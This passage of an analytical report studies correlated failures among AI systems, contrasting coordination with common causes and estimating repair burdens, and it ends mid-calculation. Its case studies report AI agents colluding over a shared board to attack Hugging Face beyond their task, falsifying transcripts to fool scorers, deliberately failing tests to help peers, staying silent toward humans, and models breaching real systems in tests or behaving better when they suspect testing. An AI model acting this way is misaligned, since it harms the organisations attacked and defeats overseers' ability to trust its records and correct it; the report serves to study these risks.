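Anthropic could conclude that its models had acted separately because it had records of what each one did. Most investigators start with less evidence, perhaps only the news that many systems did the same harmful thing in the same week. Four questions help narrow down the explanation, starting with the easiest to answer.

1. *Was there a channel between the systems, and did they use it?* If not, contagion and open agreement drop out, leaving a common cause or tacit coordination.
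2. *Did any system's action change with what the others did or said?* A change points to contagion or coordination. The lack of one favours a common cause, although systems that coordinate tacitly may have nothing to react to.
3. *Did the systems divide the work, or did any of them bear a cost for the group?* Contagion and common causes tend to produce many instances of the same act. They don't normally produce different acts that fit together, unless a developer assigned the roles.
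4. *Would each system have done the same alone?* This goes to the heart of the matter, but logs rarely answer it, because they record only what happened. It may take an experiment.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of tests in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face's computer systems. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages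 and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning.

About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents had an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat. Given only the overlap in models and this shared motive, an investigator could reasonably have blamed a common cause rather than coordination.

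The messages show that the agents influenced one another. They communicated through a software store that all of them could reach, and 53 agents posted nearly 1,200 messages there in the first three hours. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and another posted a confirmation. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

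The agents also divided the work. One of them sent hundreds of assignments to others, who often passed parts on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. During the attack, other agents took on the coordinating role, and many specialised in one part of the operation. The agents had conventions for claiming a task, pausing shared work and vetoing a plan. One agent asked for consent to email the owner of a restricted dataset, and dropped the idea when another vetoed it on ethical grounds. The conventions did not always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, received none and went ahead.

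Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests, so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. One agent that had promised to do this tried to put it off for two hours, until another urged it to keep its word because the result would "save hundreds". A shared flaw can't easily explain this, since isolated copies have no reason to fail for one another's benefit. But the sacrifices may have been smaller than they look, because recruiters sought out agents with little budget left and several volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves. One reasoned that the value of its own run was "maybe already near zero".

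It is harder to say whether each agent would have attacked Hugging Face alone, because the analysis covered only agents that used the message board, which left Wijk and colleagues with no isolated group for comparison. Many agents were already trying to cheat when they came across the board and would probably have kept trying without it. But the attack depended on login details and access that a few agents found and shared. Of 100 agents that joined at the peak, an AI classifier labelled 97 as interested in the scoring system, 25 as directly assigned by another agent and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The researchers did not check these labels closely. If they are roughly right, the tests gave the agents a reason to attack, and the agents learned from the message board what to attack and when. Shared training may also have made them more willing to cooperate; one researcher noted that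 they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

Some of the agents' similar behavior can be explained without the message board. A large fraction of them stopped at the same time early on 12 July, but Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents had foreseen this and think an outside process shut them down. Two agents seem to have independently invented the same system of personal mailboxes, about five hours apart. Many agents also falsely believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, partly because they had read the same paper about ExploitGym. Hardly any agents considered telling a human about the attack (a search of all the transcripts found at most six), and none did so. Their silence would not require an agreement if each copy tended to treat reporting as outside its task.

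The agents made the records less reliable. To fool the scorer, they developed ways to make a transcript show a different action from the one they had taken. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such entries. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to notice. Agents could also post under one another's names, though the researchers traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the specific action that produced them. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did much of the analysis. The researchers warn that the model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, and they could not rule out that it lied.

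These weaknesses matter more for ruling out coordination than for showing it. Thousands of messages, many followed by the action they requested, are strong evidence of coordination even if a few records are false. A log with no messages would be much weaker evidence against coordination, because agents may have communicated elsewhere. In this case, some agents passed information through outside services that the message board's records did not cover.

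### One faulty test environment and four developers

Other break-ins that came to light that summer also involved AI models attacking real organisations during security tests, but the evidence points to a common cause rather than coordination.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration involving Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left internet access open. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its own models on 5 August.

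Irregular was behind the tests in both cases and in a third involving OpenAI. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, quotes a spokesperson for the firm who called the cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Google had also disclosed a case by 19 September, and that Irregular attributed the breaches at all four developers to one issue. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations, all built by one outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet.

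The coupling factor here was the test environment. The four developers' models had different weights, but the same fault exposed them all to real targets. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, but Irregular notified all four developers in late July, and they went public separately. The disclosure dates are therefore not evidence that misconduct spread from one company to the next.

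It is harder to establish whether the models were in contact, because the open internet connection was a possible channel. Anthropic's own investigation found no attempt to coordinate. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, but it had the same name as the fictional target in the exercise, which would have been enough to lead each run to it without any shared information. Nothing in Hamit's account suggests that the runs divided the work or that any of them gave something up for another.

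For Google, Meta and OpenAI, the case against contact rests mainly on Irregular's explanation. A single fault would explain all the breaches without any contact, but a statement about the test environment cannot replace a search of the models' logs. Irregular also declined to tell Martin whether the fault had affected other clients. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, reports that computer scientist Alan Woodward accused the firm of using ambiguous language that made several compromises sound like one.

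The shared fault gave the models an opportunity, but they responded to it differently. Mondaq's *The Containment Failure We Warned About Just Happened Again* compares the three Claude models in Anthropic's first disclosure. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and continued. Mythos 5 noticed signs that its target was real but reasoned itself back into believing it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model broke in, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The article presents this as evidence that developers can train models to show restraint. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence because the models faced different situations.

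### Agents that follow the majority

The answers are less clear when systems can see what the others do but have no plan and nothing to gain from agreeing. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Each agent in a group started with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. One agent at a time then saw a list of all the others' current choices and chose again. As ScienceAlert notes, the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. Yet in groups of 50, copies of GPT-4 Turbo all ended up with the same option in all 20 trials, as did copies of Claude 3 Opus. Copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never reached full agreement.

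The researchers call the strength of this pull the *majority force* and write it as β. Let m be the lead of option A over option B, as a share of the group. If 30 of 50 agents favour A, then m is (30 − 20) / 50 = 0.2. For nearly all the models, the chance that the next agent chooses A is close to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2βm))

If β is 0, the agent ignores the others and chooses at random. When 60% of the agents favour A (m = 0.2), the agent's chance of choosing A is 55% if β is 0.5, 60% if β is 1, and 77% if β is 3. A β of 1 therefore roughly maintains A's lead, while a lower β tends to shrink it and a higher β tends to increase it. The same mathematics describes how the atoms in a magnet line up.

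Complete agreement needs a stronger pull, because agents occasionally stray even from a unanimous group. Each agent has about an e^(−2β) chance of straying at any time, so a group of N agents will have about N × e^(−2β) strays. That number falls to one when β is half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for a group of 50 and 3.5 for a group of 1,000.

For most models, β also gets weaker as the group grows, so at some size it drops below the level that agreement requires. De Marzo and colleagues put this critical size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above that level at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. For human groups, they cite a range of 150 to 300. Developers have since replaced all these models with more capable ones, and in the experiment, more capable models generally had larger critical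 sizes.

The agents converged because they could see one another's choices. A built-in preference for one option cannot explain the result, since the formula gives each option a 50% chance when the group is evenly split. This answers the first two questions but does not establish coordination. The agents had no work to divide, and nothing shows that they predicted one another's choices. A program that copied the most common entry in a list would behave in much the same way. The process is closest to contagion, since each choice changes the list the next agent sees. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can already work together on complex tasks. He added that in later work, groups of individually well-behaved agents settled into harmful patterns through conformity alone.

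Reaching an actual agreement seems to be harder. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of agents exchange messages to settle on a number. The agents often failed, even when none was a saboteur and none preferred a particular number. Larger groups did worse, mostly because they stalled or ran out of time. A large critical size therefore doesn't show that a thousand agents could agree on a plan, let alone carry one out.

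### Trading algorithms that profit together

In a market, systems can affect one another without messages or a list of choices, because each trade moves the price that everybody sees. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few traders know what an asset is worth. When any of them trades heavily, the price moves towards that value, which leaves less profit for all of them. The traders earn most if they all hold back, but each has a short-term incentive to trade more aggressively than the rest.

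The traders were *Q-learning* algorithms, which learn by trial and error. Each one estimates how much every action is worth in every situation, updates its estimates after each trade and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. The algorithms learned to trade less aggressively without exchanging messages. In one setting, they earned about 10% more than they would have under competition, roughly three-quarters of the way to a perfect cartel's profits.

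Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms behind these profits. When outsiders did little random trading, the price was a good indicator of what the algorithms had done. The algorithms learned to trade cautiously after a normal price and aggressively after an extreme one, so an algorithm that traded too heavily would set off a round of competition that cost everybody money. In a noisier market, the price was too poor an indicator for this to work, but the algorithms became cautious anyway. If an aggressive trade did badly through bad luck, the algorithm estimated its value as very low and stopped trying it, so it never corrected the mistake. Luck affected cautious trades less, so the algorithms kept making them. Because all the algorithms learned in the same way, they all acquired the same bias.

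Either mechanism can produce high profits, so to tell them apart, the researchers forced one of two trained algorithms to trade aggressively for a single round. This earned it extra money at the other's expense. In the quiet market, both algorithms traded aggressively in the next round, and both were worse off. In the noisy market, the first algorithm immediately returned to its usual strategy, and the other did not react, despite its loss. In another test in the quiet market, the researchers removed the previous round's price from the information the algorithms used. The algorithms could then no longer learn to punish, and the extra profits disappeared. More random trading also reduces the profits that depend on punishment but increases those that come from the bias.

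In the noisy market, the algorithms' caution has a common cause, because each one trades cautiously whatever the others do. The quiet market is closer to tacit coordination, because the values each algorithm learns include the losses that follow an aggressive trade. In effect, each one trades cautiously because of how the others would respond, although Dou and colleagues stress that the algorithms only recognise patterns and do not work out what the others are doing.

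Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection to the label is fair, especially for the noisy market, but it doesn't affect the experiment, because an algorithm that retaliates behaves differently from one that doesn't, whatever we call it. A more serious limit is that the study gave every trader the same simple algorithm in a simulated market. The researchers present it as a proof of concept.

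### Focal points and superrationality among identical copies

Forcing one system to deviate is informative only if the others can respond, so it doesn't help when all the systems act once, at the same moment, without seeing one another. Copies of the same model are the hardest case, since they may well act alike just because they are copies.

People can coordinate without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet somebody in New York if the two of them could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These answers work only because they stand out and each person can expect the other to notice this. Schelling called such an answer a *focal point*. The supply contract's renewal date is a focal point for the hospital agents trying to hold back together.

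A focal point helps those who already want to match. In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that sufficiently similar reasoners could also cooperate when each had an incentive not to. Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, that player gets $5 and the other gets nothing. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, each player gets more money by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Hofstadter reasoned that two players who think in exactly the same way will make the same choice, so they will get either $3 each or $1 each, and both should therefore cooperate. He called this reasoning *superrationality*.

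The standard objection to Hofstadter's argument is that one player's choice does not cause the other's, so each player still does better by defecting. When he invited 20 friends to play a version of the game, 14 defected. But his premise that the players will make the same choice fits AI systems better than it fits people, because two copies of a model with the same input and no randomness will choose identically.

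Tacit coordination can pass Reichenbach's common-cause test, so the test cannot show whether copies are reasoning about one another. Suppose that on the renewal date, most of the hospitals' copies stop ordering a drug. The model might have a flaw in how it handles contract dates, or each copy might be stopping to match what it predicts the others will do. In both cases, once the weights and the date are known, one copy's decision gives no further information about another's, so no amount of data about which copies stopped, and when, could distinguish the two explanations. Looking for messages, reactions or a division of labour would not help, because there would be none in either case.

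### Changing what a copy believes about the others

The two explanations differ in what a copy would have done if it had expected the others to act differently. An investigator can test this by restoring a copy with its original input, adding a statement that the other hospitals will order as usual, and running it many times. A copy with the date flaw should stop ordering about as often as before, while one that stopped in order to match the others should now place its order. To test for superrationality, the investigator would instead tell the copy that the other hospitals use a system that reasons differently, because Hofstadter's argument depends on the players being alike. The test is possible because a copy of a model can start again from the same state, whereas a person would remember the first attempt.

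The result could still mislead. Any added sentence may change a model's output for unrelated reasons, so the investigator also needs to try an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The copy might not treat the statement as true, or might treat it as a sign of a test. If it still stops ordering, its decision may nonetheless depend on the others, since it may predict that they will stop despite the assurance.

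Ballestero and colleagues ran a test of this kind and found that models matched about as often when they believed their partner was a person as when they believed it was a copy. This is some evidence that the models did not rely on being copies. They may still have taken their partners into account, because a model could expect a person and a copy to pick the same obvious answer. A more revealing test would change what the model expects its partner to choose, for example by saying that the partner usually picks the number 7.

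De Marzo and colleagues showed agents different splits of opinion, and Dou and colleagues changed what one trading algorithm did. The systems responded clearly in both experiments, but to choices that others had already made. The experiments therefore don't show what a copy does when it can only predict the others' choices.

Investigators also need access to the model. Wijk and colleagues could not query the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. In that case, the messages between the copies were enough to establish coordination. If the copies had attacked together without exchanging messages, the investigators could not have run the one test that could distinguish tacit coordination from mere similarity.

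## How to estimate the chance of a mass failure and the burden it puts on human correction

If a thousand hospital agents stop ordering a drug, somebody has to get them working again, whether they stopped because of a shared flaw or because each expected the others to stop. A team that easily handles one failure a day for years may be overwhelmed by a thousand on the same morning.

### The beta factor

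Suppose that each of the 1,000 agents has a probability of 0.001 of failing on any given day, so that one fails each day on average. If they fail independently, the chance of exactly k failures in a day is close to

P(k) = e^(−1) / k!

where k! means k × (k − 1) × ... × 1, and 0! is 1. About 37% of days then have no failures, another 37% have one, and only 2% have more than three. The chance of more than ten is about one in a hundred million, which amounts to one day in roughly 270,000 years.

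Reliability engineers allow for shared causes with a number called the *beta factor* (β), the share of a component's failures that come from a cause hitting all similar components at once. IEC 61508, a safety standard, suggests this method. If p is the chance that a component fails on a given day, then

chance that it fails on its own = (1 − β) × p

chance that all the components fail together = β × p

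With a beta factor of 0.1, each hospital agent fails on its own with probability 0.0009 a day, and all 1,000 fail together with probability 0.0001, or about once in 10,000 days (27 years). The average number of failures a day is

1,000 × 0.0009 + 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1,

exactly as before. Correlation changes only how the failures cluster. But the chance of more than ten failures on one day is now about one in 10,000, which is ten thousand times higher. Until the mass failure comes, the operator sees about 0.9 failures a day, slightly fewer than if the agents were independent, and could easily conclude that they were more reliable.

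### How long the repairs take

*Correction capacity* is the number of failing systems that people can deal with in a given time. Suppose the hospitals' technicians can repair 20 agents a day. If failures are independent, they have little to do. After a mass failure, they face 1,000 broken agents, and ordinary failures continue at up to 0.9 a day. The backlog therefore takes

1,000 / (20 − 0.9) ≈ 52 days

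to clear. (The exact answer is about a day shorter, because an agent that is already down can't fail again.)

A shared cause can increase total downtime without changing the average number of failures. Over 10,000 days, independent agents fail about 10,000 times, and if each repair takes a day, the hospitals lose 10,000 agent-days. With a beta factor of 0.1, the 9,000 separate failures account for 9,000 agent-days, but the 1,000 agents in the mass failure wait 26 days each on average, which adds 26,000 and brings the total to 35,000, three and a half times as high. The downtime from a mass failure also grows with the square of its size, because twice as many agents each wait twice as long.

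The harm depends on how long a hospital can manage without its agent. If it has a week's supply of the drug, repairing the agent within the week prevents a shortage. The table shows how many of the 1,000 hospitals run out after a mass failure.

| Repairs a day | Days to clear the backlog | Run out, with 1 day's supply | Run out, with 7 days' supply | Run out, with 30 days' supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
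| 10 | 110 | 991 | 936 | 727 |
| 20 | 52 | 981 | 866 | 427 |
| 100 | 10 | 901 | 306 | 0 |
| 200 | 5 | 801 | 0 | 0 |

The number of agents repaired in time is roughly the daily repair capacity multiplied by the days available. If harm comes within a day, even 200 repairs a day save only a fifth of the hospitals. If the hospitals have a week's supply, raising capacity from 20 to 40 repairs a day reduces shortages by only 16%, but 144 repairs a day would prevent them all.

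The table leaves out the beta factor because it affects how often mass failures happen but has almost no effect on how bad each one is. The hospitals would have one every 274 years on average at a beta factor of 0.01 and one every five and a half years at 0.5, but the backlog would take about 52 days to clear either way. For losses that the hospitals can absorb, halving the beta factor helps as much as halving the damage from each event. Rarity matters less if a single event could do permanent damage. Capacity and the speed of harm then matter most, because together they determine whether a mass failure leads to no shortages or nearly a thousand.

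### Failures that hit only some of the systems

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every system or none. Nuclear records suggest that this assumption is usually too pessimistic. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that add up to 405 common-cause events in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's database between 1997 and 2020. Only 69 of them, about one in six, disabled every component in the group.

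The NRC's analysts mostly use *alpha factors*, which allow for partial failures. In a group of m components, αₖ is the share of failure events in which exactly k of them fail from the same cause. If nₖ is the number of such events, then

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + ... + nₘ)

For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 0.0107, so about one failure event in 93 disables both pumps.

Repair is much less of a burden when a shared cause disables only some of the agents at once. Suppose a shared cause hits 100 of the hospital agents at once instead of all 1,000, but every 1,000 days on average instead of every 10,000. Shared causes still account for a tenth of each agent's failures. But the technicians can clear each backlog in about five days, and the downtime from shared causes over 10,000 days falls from 26,000 agent-days to about 2,600. An estimate of a mass failure therefore needs the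 likely size of the event as well as the beta factor.

### When one patch repairs every copy

The backlog calculation assumes that each agent needs individual attention. If all the copies have the same flaw, one correction may repair them all. The time to recover is then

time to notice + time to prepare the correction + time to deliver it,

and it barely depends on how many copies there are. If this takes two days in total, the mass failure costs the hospitals 2,000 agent-days instead of 26,000, and no hospital with a week's supply runs out. The likeness that caused the agents to fail together also makes them easy to repair together.

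A patch works only for agents it can reach. If it reaches 90% of them, the technicians still have 100 to repair by hand, which takes about five days. A patch also can't undo what the agents did before it arrived. Because every copy is sent the same patch, a mistake in it can cause another mass failure.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first send a request to a remote worker to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

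ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but some cars were probably counted more than once, since Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* puts the Bay Area fleet at just over 800. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, SFCTA reports, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

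The main limit on recovery was the supply of human help. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports about 70 remote-assistance workers in the United States and the Philippines. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts Waymo's fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 for each worker. That ratio may be adequate when cars need help at different times, but in the power cut hundreds requested it at once, so a safeguard that worked for individual cars failed.

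The failure also took up the time of emergency dispatchers, who called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The dark signals were a common cause, and the queue added a form of contagion because each new request lengthened the wait for the others.

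Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service a day later, then began sending the whole fleet an update with information about power cuts, so that cars could cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively. But the update also reduces the demand for human help, so people may check fewer of the cars' decisions.

A fixed repair rate can also be too optimistic, because some failures get harder to repair the longer they are left. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars sat in San Francisco's holiday traffic for so long that some ran out of battery. Tow trucks had to remove some of the cars.

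The closest comparison in late 2026 is a flood on 18 November, when Waymo paused its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m. after cars stalled in heavy rain. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) identifies two stalled cars and says that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. A smaller fleet limits how many cars can fail together, but a flood affecting a few streets is also a milder test than a power cut across a third of the city.

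The flood also shows that a software update can reach every car without fixing the underlying weakness in any of them. In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and updated their software after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

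Waymo now has more than 4,000 cars by GSMinfo's count, at least 50% more than it had during the power cut. Unless correction capacity has grown in proportion, a similar failure across the fleet would take longer to clear. Waymo told a city hearing in March that it had improved its ability to bring in extra staff in a crisis, but Blasting News notes that the company gave no numbers.

### The CrowdStrike update

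CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a data file to help the software detect new kinds of attack. An error in the file made Windows crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in the program the company used to check such files let this one through. The company released new versions of the software itself in stages, starting with its own staff, but did not stage the release of these data files.

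CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, the file had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a cycle of crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Even this failure was only partial, since it did not affect Macs, Linux machines, or computers that were offline during those 78 minutes.

Recovery took far longer than withdrawing the update. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows installations were online on 24 July. By 29 July the figure was about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). These percentages include computers that never crashed, so a smaller share of the crashed computers must have recovered by those dates.

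The slow step was getting the correction onto the broken machines. A computer that crashes whenever it starts may not stay up long enough to download anything, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Recovery was possible within days because thousands of organisations had their own technicians, who could all work at the same time. The hospital calculation is based on a single team. If every hospital had somebody who could repair its agent, the backlog would take about a day to clear instead of 52.

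### OpenAI's over-flattering update

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is closer to the case where one patch repairs everything. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause this. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

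ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, although not all of them would have used the new version in the few days it was available. No team could have corrected that many conversations one by one, but OpenAI could change the system they all used. It had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

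OpenAI took about three of the five days between the start of the release and the end of the rollback to notice the problem. It had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A misaligned model could be even harder to catch if, like the Claude models in Anthropic's blackmail tests, it behaved better when it concluded it was being tested.

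The rollback changed the model's later output, but it couldn't undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice. A complete account of the damage would need to count those decisions, which downtime doesn't measure.

### Why the inputs are uncertain

Nobody appears to have measured a beta factor for deployed AI systems, so the 0.1 in the hospital example is only an illustration. To estimate the real number, somebody would have to record failures across many operators, including how many systems failed each time and why.

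Borrowing a value from nuclear engineering won't solve the problem. Ma and colleagues report that the factors differ drastically between component types and between causes. For a given kind of equipment, the factor for environmental causes can be up to 16 times the general one. At the time of their paper, the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory were still exploring whether plant records could support estimates for digital control systems, which are more like AI than pumps are.

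Even the nuclear industry is running short of data. Its database contains 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and just two of those 13 were complete. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that it will make future estimates harder.

A record with no mass failures is therefore weak evidence that they are unlikely. Suppose an operator has run 1,000 agents for three years, with about one separate failure a day and no mass failure. If the true beta factor is 0.1, there was about a 90% chance of seeing no mass failure in that time, yet an estimate of the beta factor from that record alone would be zero. Even if mass failures happened once a year on average, which would put the beta factor at nearly three-quarters, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in three years.

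Few operators will have three years of data on an unchanged model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Each update can remove old flaws and introduce new ones, so an earlier version's record is weak evidence of how often the current one will fail everywhere at once.

A beta factor is the share of all a system's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. The error correlations that researchers have measured on test sets are a different quantity. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, but they counted only questions that both models had got wrong. Using 0.6 for the missing beta factor would therefore be a mistake.

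The estimate could be too high or too low. Identical copies with no randomness give the same wrong answer to the same question every time, but if each hospital asks different questions, the copies may rarely fail on the same day. Two models with very different errors could still fail at the same time because they run in the same data centre. Multiple-choice tests would not have revealed the risk of Waymo's queue or CrowdStrike's file, because neither failure came from models giving the same wrong answer.

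Other inputs are easier to obtain. An operator can count its copies, time a rollback and hold a drill to measure how many requests its staff can handle in an hour. With these figures, it could tell whether people could repair a mass failure in time, even without knowing how likely one is. After the San Francisco power cut, Koopman argued in the Cyprus Mail article that regulators should require proof that robotaxi companies could handle an earthquake. A company could provide much of that proof without knowing when an earthquake will happen.

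## When a mass failure that nobody planned could become irreversible

Technicians who can repair 20 agents a day need about seven weeks to get all thousand hospital agents working again, so this failure is slow to fix but reversible. A mass failure becomes irreversible only if something prevents the repairs from ever being finished, such as the deaths of the people who would make them or the loss of the equipment they need. This can happen without anyone planning it, but only if several things go wrong together.

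### The argument and its evidence

The argument has four premises:

1. Essential services depend on similar AI systems.
2. A shared cause makes many of those systems fail within the same period.
3. People cannot restore the services before lasting harm occurs.
4. The harm removes the means of recovery.

Each premise builds on the ones before it, and evidence for one does little to support the next. If someone gave each of the four premises a 50% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, they would give the whole argument a 1 in 16 chance.

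There is good evidence that many institutions share a few models. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes this problem in British finance, where a firm cannot see how many others rely on the same outside model and cannot remove the shared risk through its own controls. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified this concentration as a possible source of systemic risk. But a shared supplier is not enough to make a failure irreversible, and the number of customers a model has doesn't show how many could manage without it. A bank that uses a model to draft letters can have its staff write them when the model fails, but a bank that has replaced its fraud investigators with a model may have no substitute.

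The premise about a shared cause has the strongest support, since the CrowdStrike update and the San Francisco power cut each disabled many systems at once. Buying from more companies may not help much. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which language models traded a single asset. Two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose each of N systems makes errors with a variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Then

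variance of the average error = r + (1 − r) / N

If r is 0.2, going from 10 systems to 1,000 lowers the variance only from 0.28 to about 0.2, and adding more systems can't bring it below 0.2. If the errors were independent, the same increase would lower it from 0.1 to 0.001. The market was simplified, so the result may not carry over to hospitals or power grids.

Some causes could affect nearly every developer's models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, lists tampering with training data, methods that bypass the safeguards of many models, and flaws in widely used software standards for connecting models to tools. It also lists malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, which would be contagion.

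The premise that people could not restore a service in time is plausible for some services and false for others. A bank might tolerate a two-day interruption, but one that long in intensive care would kill patients. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that correcting a model after deployment is difficult because doing so disrupts the operations that rely on it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a related problem, in which an organisation has the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off but no workable way to continue without it.

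The claim that the harm would remove the means of recovery has the least support. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can recover from a loss of control only if there are systems at every relevant level that can absorb failures, reset and rebuild. An investigator could look for these systems, but the argument doesn't establish whether they are missing. The CrowdStrike failure did not come close to removing the means of recovery, because it left the technicians and their tools intact.

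### Three ways a mass failure could end

The failure could itself kill many people. Suppose agents control chlorine dosing at most of a country's waterworks, and a bad update makes them all stop dosing while reporting that the water is safe. Many people might die before anyone found the cause. The agents would need a shared flaw and control over something many lives depend on, but they would not need goals of their own. The deaths would be irreversible even if the agents were switched off the next day.

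The damage could also destroy correction capacity, if the failed systems support the services that repairs require. Suppose that every 100 hospital agents out of action cause three further breakdowns a day among laboratories, suppliers and ambulance services, and that these add to the work of the same technicians and cause further breakdowns at the same rate. With B systems broken and 20 repairs a day, the backlog changes each day by

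0.03 × B − 20

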